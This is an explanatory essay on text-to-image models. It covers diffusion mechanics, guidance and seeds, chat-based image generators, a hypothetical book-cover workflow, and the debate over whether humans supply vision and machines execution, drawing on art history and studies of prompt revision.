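# Human vision and machine execution in making images with text-to-image models

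## How a text-to-image model makes a picture, and where a person can act

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. These models reached the general public in 2022, and their makers have since built them into chat assistants, search engines and office software. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that the company's products generate more than 3 billion images a week. Users include illustrators, art directors and people who have never been paid to draw.

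People often say that the human supplies the vision and the machine supplies the execution. Vision means deciding what picture should exist and what would make it right. Execution means turning those decisions into a finished picture. If this division is accurate, cheap execution mainly threatens the incomes of people who sell rendering, and leaves unharmed, or even helps, people who sell ideas and judgement. Testing it requires knowing what the program does with a prompt and how much of the picture the prompt determines.

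### From noise to picture

Most of the systems that artists can run and modify on their own computers are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts with a pattern of random pixel values, like the static on an untuned television, and makes an image by removing this noise in many small steps.

Developers train such a model by damaging pictures on purpose. They take a captioned picture, add a known amount of noise, and have a neural network (a very large function with adjustable numbers inside it) estimate the noise they added. Since they know the right answer, they can adjust the numbers a little to shrink the error, and then do the same with the next picture, many millions of times over. Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the procedure the form that most later work follows. The damaged picture at step *t* is

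$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon$$

The symbol $x_0$ stands for the clean picture, written as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. The noise $\epsilon$ is a list of the same length whose entries are independent random draws from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The step number $t$ runs from 0, the clean picture, to $T$, the noisiest. $\bar{\alpha}_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the picture remains. A schedule sets $\beta_t$, the variance of the noise added at step $t$, which leaves $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$'s up to that step. When $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.81, the picture has a weight of 0.9 and the noise a weight of about 0.44. When it is 0.01, the picture's weight is 0.1 and a viewer would see only static.

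Training minimises the average squared difference between the true noise $\epsilon$ and the network's estimate, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers. The equation gives $x_t$ directly for any step $t$, so the developers can pick $t$ at random each time without adding the noise bit by bit.

To generate a picture, a program starts with pure noise and runs the noising process in reverse. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) explains that this is possible because, with enough steps and a sensible noise schedule, $x_T$ is almost exactly pure noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, and by the last one the original picture's weight is about 0.006. The network estimates the noise in $x_T$, and the program removes some of it and feeds the slightly cleaner result back into the network. This repeats until the program reaches $x_0$, a new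 picture.

Why not remove all the noise at once? Rearranging the equation does give an estimate of the finished picture at any moment:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

Near the start, the static is compatible with a huge number of pictures, and a network trained to minimise squared error returns a blur close to their average. Removing a little noise narrows the range, so the next estimate is sharper. Broad layout tends to settle in the early steps and texture in the late ones. A person who dislikes the layout therefore usually does best to start again from new noise. If only a detail such as a sleeve is wrong, they can redo it and keep the rest of the picture.

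A separate network turns the prompt into lists of numbers, $c$. At every step, the denoising network takes these in along with the noisy picture, so its noise estimate becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$. The prompt shifts each estimate towards the kind of picture that had similar captions in the training data, rather than giving the program a list of drawing instructions to carry out in order.

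### Seed, steps and guidance

On its own that pull is often weak, and early models gave pictures that only loosely matched the words. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans found a remedy, classifier-free guidance. During training the developers blank out some of the captions, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with a prompt and without. At each step of generation the program then computes both estimates and exaggerates the difference:

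$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

Here $\tilde{\epsilon}$ is the estimate the program uses, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, and $s$ is the guidance strength. At $s=0$ the words have no effect, and at $s=1$ the program uses the ordinary estimate for the prompt. Above 1, it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. If the estimate for some pixel value is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, then at $s=7$, a typical setting for Stable Diffusion, the program uses 0.9. Higher guidance makes the images match the words more closely but vary less from one to the next, and very high values make them harsh and oversaturated.

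*Prompting for Discovery* (Almeda, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect in a column of seven portraits that differ only in guidance strength, made with DreamSheets, the paper's spreadsheet for generating images. The first portrait is blurry, and the later ones gain detail and contrast while the rest of the picture changes little.

The number of steps is the least interesting of the three settings. Too few steps leave details smeared or malformed. The original procedure took 1,000 steps, but with the faster methods that followed, steps beyond a certain point, often between 20 and 50, add time and change the picture very little. Some newer models need only a handful.

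The seed is the number that fixes the random starting pattern, so the same prompt, settings and seed give the same image. It also influences details that the prompt leaves out. Almeda and colleagues give an example that combines five prompts, all for a portrait of a woman but in different art styles, with three seeds. Images that share a seed have similar composition and colour despite their different styles, and in one group most of the women appear in profile, facing right, although no prompt mentioned a profile.

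The woman's pose is a delegated choice, meaning a visible feature of the image that the person left open and the model determined. There are always many such choices, because thirty words cannot specify the more than three million numbers that make up an image 1,024 pixels square. A huge number of pictures would fit the same prompt, and the seed determines which one the model produces, so a user can get many different images from one prompt by changing the seed.

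### Image generators inside chat assistants

The best-known image generators of late 2026 hide most of this machinery. The change began in early 2025, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image model, which quickly went viral, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. Google released its first Nano Banana model that August (Raisinghani, 2026, *Nano Banana 2*).

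These models are part of, or closely related to, the language models that run the chat. A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. It can make a picture the same way if developers first represent pictures as visual tokens, each standing for a small patch. The model predicts these tokens in sequence, and a decoder turns them into pixels. In a hybrid design, the language model determines the content and a diffusion model renders it. Both designs involve randomness because the program draws each token from a range of likely ones.

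It is hard to tell which design a given product uses. In 2025, OpenAI described its first such model as autoregressive, meaning that it predicts an image token by token. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* does not describe the current architecture. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the official description of the model better known as Nano Banana 2, states that the model builds on the chat model Gemini 3 Flash and measures the model's image output in tokens, which is consistent with either design.

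For the user, the larger difference is editing by conversation. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* recommends it as the way to refine an image, using the example of an infographic on photosynthesis in the style of a children's cookbook. The follow-up prompt asks for a Spanish version and adds, "Do not change any other elements of the image." This instruction is meant to prevent edits the user didn't ask for. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google's image editor, Google Pics, became less likely to make such edits when Google moved it to a newer model in November.

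Some of these systems also plan a picture before drawing it, which is hard to classify as execution. With a reasoning model attached, ChatGPT Images 2.0 could plan an image, check the result and produce up to eight related pictures, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Reasoning and Sharper Text Rendering*.

OpenAI's current model is ChatGPT Images 2.5, released on 8 September 2026, which developers can buy in two versions, the fast Flare and the more precise Sunburst. Google's main model is Nano Banana 2.1, out since 6 October according to Schwartz (2026), in *Nano Banana 2.1 Now In Google AI Mode In Search*, though Google still recommends the older Nano Banana Pro for the most complex work. Midjourney, an independent company popular with artists, dates version 8.1 to 30 April 2026. According to *Midjourney 8.2*, a guide by the software vendor VidMuse, version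 8.2 has been the default since 24 July. ByteDance's Seedream and xAI's Grok Imagine also compete. The top systems perform similarly. In Google DeepMind's own tests in February, human raters' overall preferences put Nano Banana 2, with reasoning and search switched on, 32 points above OpenAI's model of the time. If the points work like chess ratings, Nano Banana 2 would win about 55 comparisons in 100.

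### One book cover, from brief to delivery

In a hypothetical commission, a small publisher needs a cover for a crime novel set in a fishing village in the 1950s. In the brief, the editor tells a freelance designer the genre, the likely readers and the page size, and forbids showing a corpse.

A person first acts by choosing the idea. The designer reads the manuscript and notices that the solution depends on a missing oar. She decides to show an empty rowing boat with a single oar, lying on the mud at low tide and seen from straight above. She has not used a model yet. She could have asked a chat assistant for twenty concepts and taken one, but then the idea would have come partly from the assistant.

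Then she writes the prompt: "An empty rowing boat on estuary mud at low tide, seen from directly above, one oar missing, grey dawn light, muted gouache illustration, empty space in the upper third for a title." This is fairly detailed, but it doesn't specify the boat's colour or angle, the pattern of the mud, or whether there are footprints. Longer prompts have gaps too. One of Google's sample prompts, for a magazine cover, specifies the lettering, the barcode, the position of the date and the orange plaster wall behind the shelf, but not the age, face or hair of the woman in the portrait.

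OpenAI, the model's maker, also intervenes at this stage by checking requests before the model draws and images before the user sees them. If the editor had wanted a gruesome corpse after all, the system might have refused the designer's request or produced something milder than she described. When OpenAI tested Sunburst with violent prompts written to break its rules, the system produced an acceptable image for 83.1% of them and blocked 16.3%. It should refuse or soften requests for ordinary crime covers far less often.

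The third point where a person can act is the settings. In a diffusion program, the designer chooses the image's proportions, the guidance strength and the number of steps. She can also keep the seed fixed while changing a word to see that word's effect. She would have fewer settings in a chat assistant. The controls OpenAI advertises for Images 2.5 are templates, comments placed directly on the picture, and a rough sketch used as a guide.

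A person can also change the generation process in ways that no settings panel allows. In *Noise Pilot*, Smith, Almeda and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lets artists rearrange the denoising loop, and gave it to nine artists for two weeks. Some made images that prompting alone cannot produce. One technique the tool supports, the visual anagram, combines two noise estimates at every step, each for a different subject, so that a single picture shows one subject upright and the other when turned. These nine artists like to tinker, so their work doesn't indicate what most users do, but it shows that a person can have ideas about the process as well as the picture.

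Selection comes fourth. The designer generates forty images and discards most of them at a glance. In one, a thin channel of water curves from the boat up towards the space for the title and leads the eye there. She keeps the image because of the channel, which she had neither asked for nor thought of. She sends it to the editor with two others, and the editor also picks the one with the channel.

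The boat in it has two oars. Image models are bad at leaving things out, since the word "oar" makes them draw oars whatever words surround it. The fifth point where she can act is local repair. She can mask the extra oar and have the model regenerate only that patch, ask for the change in conversation, or paint the oar out. If she asks in words, she should check the result, because Google DeepMind lists occasional confusion of left and right among Nano Banana 2's known limitations.

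The last point where a person can act is in finishing the cover. A front cover of six by nine inches, printed at 300 dots per inch, needs 1,800 by 2,700 pixels before the margin for trimming, so a smaller image needs enlarging. The designer sets the title and the author's name in a page-layout program, adjusts the colours for print, and adds the spine and the back-cover text. A current model could letter the title well enough, but the back-cover text is riskier because Google DeepMind's list also mentions small text and long paragraphs. The editor approves the file and the publisher pays the invoice.

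The channel of water that won the editor over came from a seed, and the oar on which the whole idea rests is missing only because somebody noticed a mistake and corrected it. Someone who saw only the prompt and the finished cover wouldn't know this, and would say that the designer had the vision and the model did the work. At which of the six points (idea, prompt, settings, selection, local repair and finishing) does someone make the decisions that matter, and who is it?

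## What "vision" and "execution" mean

Vision includes a standard for judging the picture as well as an idea for it. The designer of the crime cover had the idea of a boat with one oar, but she also knew that readers should notice the missing oar and that the title needed room. A person with a standard can reject an attractive picture even if it matches every word of the prompt.

*What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) lists questions that people working with generative AI can ask themselves. One of them is a good test of whether someone has a vision or merely wishes for a picture: which visually impressive output would you reject anyway, and why? Someone who just wants a picture with a boat in it for the hallway can't answer this, because almost any competent picture of a boat will satisfy them.

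Taste is the ability to tell better pictures from worse ones. A collector may have excellent taste without having a particular picture in mind. A specification records some decisions so that somebody else can act on them. The editor's brief was a specification, and so is a prompt. A prompt leaves out much of the vision behind it, and sometimes there is none, as when a user copies a popular prompt from a forum.

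Execution adds to how a picture looks only because no vision specifies everything. Whoever does the execution has to decide the rest. Most of the disagreement about image models is about how much these decisions matter.

### Patrons, workshops and cameras

Artists divided this work among several people long before computers. In 1485 Fra Bernardo, the prior of a foundling hospital in Florence, signed a contract with the painter Domenico Ghirlandaio for an altarpiece showing the Adoration of the Magi. Ghirlandaio had to follow an agreed drawing, paint with his own hand and use ultramarine worth about four florins an ounce. Fra Bernardo could judge the result and pay less than the agreed 115 florins if he thought it worth less. Although the patron chose the subject and materials and judged the result, hardly anyone would say that the vision was his, because Ghirlandaio worked out the figures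 and how to arrange them.

In a master's workshop, the master composes the picture, but pupils do more of the painting. Peter Paul Rubens described this division of work in a 1618 letter offering pictures to the English diplomat Dudley Carleton. Some were entirely by his own hand, one was his except for an eagle by Frans Snyders, and others were pupils' work that he had retouched or would retouch. Rubens had taught his pupils his standard, and he could paint over anything that fell short of it.

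The work of the American artist Sol LeWitt is the clearest example of vision separated from execution. His *Paragraphs on Conceptual Art* (1967) describes a kind of art in which the artist makes all the decisions beforehand and "the execution is a perfunctory affair." From 1968 he designed wall drawings for other people to make from his instructions. For one from 1971, the drafters place fifty points at random, spread evenly over a wall, and join them all with straight lines. If every point connects to every other, that makes 1,225 lines, and LeWitt didn't choose the position of any of them. The vision is still his because he decided that any arrangement following the rule is correct, rather than leaving the positions open because he never thought about them. BOMB's *Sol Lewitt Interview* (2003) places his work in the tension between what can be said and what can be shown. Everyone who writes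 a prompt faces the same tension, usually without having chosen it as a subject.

The film director Alfred Hitchcock liked to say that his films were finished before shooting began, because the script and storyboards had fixed them. Mike Leigh starts without a script and builds the story through months of improvisation with the actors. Critics credit both directors with the vision of their films, but only Hitchcock's account of himself fits the idea that the vision is complete before execution begins. Leigh can watch his actors, respond and ask for something else, and they understand why he is asking.

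A photographer chooses where to stand and when to press the shutter, and the camera records the details without further instruction. Much of the judgement may come later, when the photographer picks from the contact sheet. Garry Winogrand, who photographed American street life, died in 1984 and left about 2,500 rolls of undeveloped film. In 1988 the Museum of Modern Art in New York showed some of this late work, selected by its curator, John Szarkowski. It is hard to say whose vision the selection represented, because Winogrand had chosen the places and moments according to his own taste but never had the chance to judge the pictures and reject most of them.

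Copyright law has its own test of authorship, but in ordinary usage people credit the vision to whoever makes the decisions the picture depends on, even if someone else does the manual work. Having a veto strengthens a claim to the vision, but Fra Bernardo's veto wasn't enough to make the vision his.

### Counting the choices

Applied to image models, the popular formula is a short argument:

1. The prompt expresses the person's idea.
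2. The model only carries the idea out.
3. So the vision is the person's.

Premise 1 can fail because the idea came from somewhere else. Ghosh and Fossas remarked in *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (2022) that language models could one day write the prompts too, and chat assistants now do so on request. It can also fail because the words don't convey the idea. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) treats two old problems from linguistics as basic to text-to-image systems. A description may be ambiguous, so that it fits two different ideas, or it may leave features open. For *Artists, AI, and the Artistic Process*, Zhou (2024) interviewed 23 students and recent graduates of four American art schools. One of them, an industrial designer, wanted a fashion runway with small plants growing out of cracked concrete, but Midjourney didn't produce it until he attached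 a photograph of such cracks. Current models accept sketches and photographs alongside the text, which makes premise 1 easier to satisfy than it was for the people Zhou interviewed.

Premise 2 is the weaker one, and a rough count shows why. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so picking one of *N* equally likely options takes $\log_2 N$ bits. Suppose a person draws each word of a twenty-word prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000, with every word equally likely:

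$$20 \times \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 312 \text{ bits}$$

This is an overestimate, since real English is much more predictable. Choosing one image out of four adds 2 bits, and choosing one out of a hundred adds about 6.6. An image 1,024 pixels square, saved as a modest 100-kilobyte file, takes up 800,000 bits. Engineers can compress it further. *Joint Degradation-Aware Arbitrary-Scale Super-Resolution for Variable-Rate Extreme Image Compression* (2026) describes the most extreme methods as often working below 0.1 bits per pixel, or about 105,000 bits for this image. Together, the prompt and a choice among a hundred images amount to 0.04% of the 100-kilobyte file and 0.3% of the smaller one.

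Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*, built a system that stores a picture in a tiny code and has a diffusion model regenerate it from the code. They tested it on images 256 pixels square and cut the code down to as few as 16 bits. The regenerated pictures looked natural and recognisable as pictures of something at almost every code size, but they resembled the original steadily less as the code shrank. Since the pictures look good even at 16 bits, a good-looking result is no evidence that the person's few hundred bits determined much of it.

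The person's share of the picture depends on whether the count includes what the model learned in training. The 0.04% figure includes it, which leaves 99.96% to the model. But someone who already has the model and the settings can rebuild the image exactly from the prompt and the seed. If the program uses a 32-bit seed, which allows about 4.3 billion starting patterns, the prompt and seed total 344 bits. The person supplied 312 of those, or 91%.

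Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, worked out a measure for text that takes it for granted. They divide the information that the person's input $x$ and the output $y$ have in common by all the information in the output:

$$\phi = \frac{I(x;y)}{I(y)}, \qquad I(x;y) = I(y) - I(y\mid x)$$

Here $I(y)$ is the surprise of the text, the negative logarithm of the probability of the model writing it unprompted, and $I(y\mid x)$ is the surprise that remains once the model has the input. A request to edit an existing text scored 92.86%, and a request for help with creative writing scored 16.14%. The measure agreed with human annotators on 95.93% of 1,500 pairs, though the comparisons were made easier by using only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. Xie and colleagues warn against equating information with creativity or originality,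 and the same warning applies to the crude count for images. Bits measure how much somebody decided, and a bit that specifies the grain of the mud counts as much as one that specifies the missing oar.

The best reply on behalf of premise 2 is that most of the 800,000 bits describe things that no artist chooses either. A landscape photographer doesn't place the blades of grass, and a painter doesn't plan the ridge that each bristle leaves in the paint. If having a vision required choosing such details, nobody would ever have had one.

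The reply works for mud but not for everything a model settles, because some delegated choices are large. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about unfinished images by reading the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 at three points in its 28 steps. Many of the questions concerned things the prompt had left out, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was just "capital letter a". Answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6, which suggests that the diffusion model had largely settled those features by then. Answers about textures, clothing and colour improved a good deal as the noise cleared. The timing is less certain for these later features, because a poor answer at an early step might only mean that the language model misread the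 activity. A painter would call layout, lighting and viewpoint the composition, and would not consider arranging them perfunctory.

Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim, but a narrower version can be true, in which the model settles only what the person is content to leave open. This was the case for LeWitt with his fifty points. It is also the case for someone who types a one-line prompt and takes the first image, but only if they wouldn't have minded a different one.

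### Ideas that form in the making

The count is based on the assumption that the person has an idea first and the model fills it in afterwards. R. G. Collingwood, an Oxford philosopher, argued in *The Principles of Art* (1938) that this order belongs to craft and not to art. A craftsman knows what he is going to make before he makes it, whereas an artist doesn't know what he is expressing until he has expressed it. On this view, good painters paint things partly to find out what those things are like. If he was right, an artist has no finished vision to hand over, and artists who leave the painting to a machine lose that way of finding out.

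However, Collingwood allowed that the same object can be both art and craft, and a commissioned picture involves a lot of craft. The publisher knew what the crime cover had to do before anyone started drawing it. Collingwood's objection therefore applies more strongly to a personal painting than to the illustration work that most people in the trade are paid for.

Donald Schön of MIT came to a similar view by studying professionals at work. *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) follows an architecture teacher, Quist, as he helps a student fit a school onto an awkward slope. Quist imposes a simple geometry on the site and starts drawing. The drawing has consequences he hadn't planned, including a gallery that proves more important than it first seemed, and he adjusts the design to suit them. Schön called this reflection in action. Similarly, several of the art students told Zhou that they valued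 the concept above the execution but also refined the concept by executing it.

LeWitt, by contrast, argued in *Sentences on Conceptual Art* that an artist who changes his mind midway through the execution compromises the result. Settling the idea before starting is a coherent way to work, and the formula of human vision and machine execution describes it well, but few illustrators would say they work that way.

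The best answer to Collingwood and Schön is that people also form ideas by selecting and revising. Once the cover's designer had seen the channel of water, it became part of what would make the cover right. Cao builds an account of authorship around such moments. A creator's reasons may form and change along the way, provided that the creator weighs the change, that the new reasons affect what happens next, and that the creator can reject the system's default direction and take one it never offered. Keeping the channel and then moving the title to suit it probably meets these conditions, while pressing the button again until something pleases does not.

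I don't think this fully answers the objection. Someone drawing with a pencil can react to each mark, while a generated image arrives with its layout, light and colour already in place, so the person discovers things after the composing instead of during it. Cao adds that rejecting an image may not change the tendency that produced it, so the next batch drifts back to the same default style.

The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art" (*The New Yorker*, August 2024) that a story of ten thousand words contains something like ten thousand choices and a hundred-word prompt about a hundred. The program has to make the rest, he argued, either by taking a kind of average of what other writers chose, which is dull, or by imitating one writer, which is derivative. He also argued that a few big choices cannot replace the many small ones, because the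 artistry lies in how the two fit together. In an interview in Erickson's *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (2025), he compared prompts with vehicle controls. A pilot's yoke needs more degrees of freedom than a steering wheel because an aeroplane can move in more ways than a car. Pictures can vary in an enormous number of ways, and Photoshop offers a great many controls for them, but a short prompt offers very few. According to the Asian American Initiative's *Award-winning author Ted Chiang to Columbia students* (2026), he stressed at Columbia University this spring that art takes time because artists decide things as they create.

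Henry Oliver objected within days in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong* (2024). He agreed that AI was making poor art but denied that the nature of the technology ruled out good art, and he thought the reason for its failures was still a mystery. An example in Chiang's own essay weakens his argument more. The film director Bennett Miller made more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL·E 2, revising them repeatedly, to arrive at twenty for an exhibition. Keeping one image in 5,000 conveys only about 12 bits of information, yet anyone who rejects 4,999 pictures for each one they keep is plainly applying a standard. Chiang accepted that such work could be art but doubted that AI companies would find many customers for such a laborious method.

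His argument is sound for a short prompt and the first image, but it weakens as the person contributes more. Current tools accept sketches and comments on the picture, which add degrees of freedom in his sense. He also said a good tool should be predictable, so that a practised user knows what each action will do, but random seeds make this hard to achieve.

### Where the formula gets its appeal

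The formula is common, despite being so rough, partly because it sells software. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025) examined how the press and the industry talk about AI in the arts. The study covered 188 articles from 19 outlets, selected from 1,720 Google and Bing results from 2020 onwards, and 19 product descriptions from AI companies. It found five recurring preferences, for automation over manual work, efficiency over exploration, concept over execution, the finished artefact over the process, and skills that people pick up quickly over skills that take years. A slogan from the video-editing company Descript, "Let your creativity flow, and make AI do the rest," expresses most of these preferences.

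The researchers reject the idea that manual work holds creativity back. Small adjustments that look like busywork to a software company may be a crucial part of the process for the person making them. Handing them over also leaves more details to the model, which the researchers think could make pictures more alike. They mention the artist Anna Ridler, who builds her own training sets from thousands of images and exhibits them beside the model's output to keep the labour visible. They also complain that artists seldom speak in this coverage, though artists would face lower prices and shorter deadlines if clients came to believe it.

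The researchers' evidence is about what people say, so it can't show whether execution really is separable from ideas. The sample also leaves out outlets that published only occasionally on the subject, and the researchers acknowledge that they used their own judgement in selecting and reading the material. Still, a client who has come to believe in "concept over execution" may well pay less for execution, however pictures are actually made.

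### Shares of decisions

Vision and execution are better treated as shares of the decisions behind a picture than as jobs that belong to different parties. The decisions need weighting, and a simple way is to imagine each feature coming out differently and ask whether anyone would have minded. On the crime cover, a second oar would have ruined the idea, and the designer both chose a single oar and made sure the picture had only one. She also chose the view from above. The channel of water counts as partly hers, because she kept it after seeing that it helped the title. Nobody would have cared if the mud had been a little browner, so the model's tens of thousands of bits about mud get almost no weight.

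A person's share of the vision and execution can vary widely from one day to the next. If she asks a chat assistant for a concept, lets it write the prompt and accepts the first result, she has contributed a request and an approval, which is less than Fra Bernardo did. If she draws the composition herself and has the model colour it, she is closer to Rubens with a quick pupil. Most working methods fall between these two, and the shares change with every sketch, rejection and repair.

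Job titles are a poor guide to how much of the vision and execution each person contributes. Two of the illustrators Zhou interviewed held concept design positions. One was in charge of the concepts, while the other usually received a sketch from a design lead and took care of the visuals. Companies now give models nearly the same role as the second illustrator.

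## Writing and revising prompts

If the model replaces the second illustrator, the prompt replaces the design lead's sketch. Words convey layout less well than a sketch does, but a person can change them in seconds and soon see a new picture. People can therefore leave many decisions until they have seen a result, then reword the prompt for the next one. Changing a prompt in response to earlier results, or to a new version of the model, is called prompt adaptation. Two large studies have tried to measure how much it contributes, and their answers seem incompatible at first.

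### What a prompt contains

The prompt for the crime cover had a subject (an empty rowing boat on mud), a composition (seen from above, with space at the top), a medium (gouache), a kind of light and an exclusion (the missing oar). Hobbyists in 2022 used a stranger format, unlike the way anyone would describe a picture to another person. *Prompting AI Art* (Oppenlaender, Linder and Silvennoinen, 2023) reproduces a template from that year, which consists of the medium, the subject, artists' names, details and finally the name of a website that hosts pictures. A common ending was "trending on artstation", after a portfolio site popular with game artists. Users added such phrases, along with "8k" and "unreal engine" (software for rendering video games), because they had found that the images came out more polished, whatever the subject.

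McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024), in *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, analysed more than 3 million prompts. They compared prompts for Stable Diffusion and Midjourney from 2022 with Midjourney prompts from October and November 2023. In the Stable Diffusion prompts, the most common phrase was "highly detailed", and two of the top four mentioned ArtStation. By late 2023, ArtStation had dropped out of the top ten, and "white background" was the most common phrase. Users also named the same few artists less often. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish illustrator, appeared in 9.58% of the Stable Diffusion prompts that named anybody, while the most popular name in 2023, the film director Wes Anderson, appeared in 0.51%.

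Many people wanted colouring books, fantasy art or Christmas cards, and McCormack and colleagues conclude that most of the use was recreational. Three quarters of the 2023 users entered fewer than 15 prompts in 16 days. Professionals may be under-represented, because Midjourney lets subscribers to its more expensive plans hide their prompts. Hardly any of the most common terms concern composition, although these terms are only a rough guide to whole prompts. The closest are "white background" and a request for a wide format. Many users seem to have specified a subject and a surface appearance, and left the arrangement of the picture to the model.

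For exclusions, which image models handle badly in the main prompt, many diffusion programs have a second box, the negative prompt. The program puts the negative prompt, $n$, where the guidance formula had the empty prompt:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,n) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,n)\big)$$

Guidance now pushes the picture away from $n$ as well as towards $c$. Oppenlaender and colleagues used a pedestrian crossing to explain this to participants in one of their experiments. Entering "zebra" as a negative term, they said, might remove the stripes and leave a plain road. One participant put a monarch butterfly in both boxes and got a worse picture. This is unsurprising given the formula, because both estimates include the butterfly and subtracting one from the other removes much of it. The designer of the crime cover would have trouble too, because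 putting "oar" in the negative box would also push away the oar she wants.

### How a session develops

The best record of how people revise comes from Midjourney, whose users long worked in public channels on the messaging platform Discord. Lin (2025), in *Learning to Prompt*, collected public messages from June 2022 to January 2025 and drew a random sample of 500 users who had written at least 50 prompts in each of versions 3, 4, 5 and 6. Together they had written 1,160,773 prompts. Lin grouped similar prompts by the same user into 95,545 sessions, each representing work on one picture. In slides on the study, Lin gives this as a typical session:

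| Time | Prompt | What the user did |
|---|---|---|
| 14:23 | Cat | Began with the subject |
| 14:25 | Cat, blue shirt | Added a detail |
| 14:26 | Cat, green shirt | Changed the colour |
| 14:28 | Cat, green shirt | Tried the same words again |
| 14:31 | Cat, green shirt, drink coffee | Added an action |
| 14:32 | Cat, green shirt, drink soda | Changed the drink |

The repetition at 14:28 makes sense because a new seed gives a new picture, perhaps a better one. In longer sessions people also add words as they go. They tend to change words near the beginning of the prompt, which influence the picture most, before those near the end.

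As a session goes on, its prompts also become more similar to the last one. Lin takes this as a sign that people are converging on a desired outcome. It is weak evidence of a goal, though, because someone making small, aimless changes would also get closer to wherever they happened to stop. Long sessions are unusual. At least half consist of a single prompt, and 99% have 18 or fewer.

*PromptMap* (2025) describes how artists exploring ideas, for a film for example, kept returning to earlier attempts. Sometimes they wanted to start again from a better one, and sometimes they wanted to work out how the model had interpreted their words. The usual interface made this laborious because it showed their attempts as one long list.

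### What people gain by looking at their results

To put a number on this kind of learning, Lin treats a session as a search, like shopping for a camera when similar cameras tend to be of similar quality. The imagined user goes through five steps:

1. The user has a guess about how good a picture each candidate prompt would give. The candidates are about 22 real prompts similar to those in the session.
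2. The user submits the prompt that promises the largest gain after allowing for the cost of trying it. This cost is mostly mental effort, since a prompt costs less than ten cents on average and the picture takes less than a minute.
3. The user looks at the picture and judges it.
4. The user revises the guesses about all the candidates, especially those most similar to the prompt just tried.
5. If no candidate promises enough improvement to justify the cost, the user stops. Otherwise the user returns to step 2.

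The gain that prompt $j$ promises in step 2 is

$$G_j = \int_{u^*}^{\infty} (u-u^*)\,f_j(u)\,du \;-\; c$$

where $u^*$ is the value of the best picture so far, $f_j$ describes the user's beliefs about the value $u$ of the next picture, and $c$ is the cost. Only results better than $u^*$ count, because the user can always keep the earlier picture. A risky prompt may therefore be worth trying even if it will probably disappoint.

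Step 4 uses the rule

$$\mu_{\text{new}}(i) = \mu(i) + \frac{\kappa(i,j)}{\kappa(j,j)+\sigma^2}\,\big(u_j - \mu(j)\big)$$

Here $\mu(i)$ is the value the user expects from prompt $i$, and $u_j$ is the value of the picture that prompt $j$ produced. The covariance $\kappa(i,j)$ is larger when the two prompts are more alike, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance due to luck. Suppose the user expects a value of 5 from every prompt, tries a mountain in neon colours and gets a picture worth only 2. If $\kappa(j,j)$ is 4 and $\sigma^2$ is 2, the user now expects 3 from the same prompt, 4 from a similar prompt with a covariance of 2, and still 5 from an unrelated one. The user will probably try something less like neon mountains next.

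Lin fitted the model to sessions about landscapes and then removed the learning by setting the covariance between different prompts to zero. The simulated users then work through a list of prompts made at the outset, whatever the pictures look like. On average, they need 313% more prompts to reach the last prompt of the real session, or about 21 where a real user needed 5. With another way of choosing the candidates, they need 284% more.

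The comparison is biased in favour of learning, because real users often arrived at their last prompt through what they had seen along the way, and someone who couldn't learn might have been satisfied with a different picture. The result probably also depends on the number of candidates, since a blind search through a longer list takes longer. The second calculation doesn't test this, because Lin chose the settings to give about the same number of candidates.

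Experiments with a fixed target are a useful way to check whether revising prompts helps. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?*, Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to recreate ten images each, with ten attempts per image. Over the 2,000 prompts, revision brought the results substantially closer to the targets, as measured by both the participants' own rankings and image-similarity software.

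*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with less encouraging results. The researchers generated 554 images with ten models and asked 277 people to recreate them, using the same model that had made each one, so the model could produce the target. Each person had five attempts. Other people judged the recreations unsatisfactory 60% of the time, and found the fifth attempt closer than the first in only 62% of cases, when chance would give 50%. The researchers also had software rewrite people's first prompts without information about the target. These blind rewrites produced more than half as much improvement as people's own revisions, so part of what looks like learning comes from having several tries.

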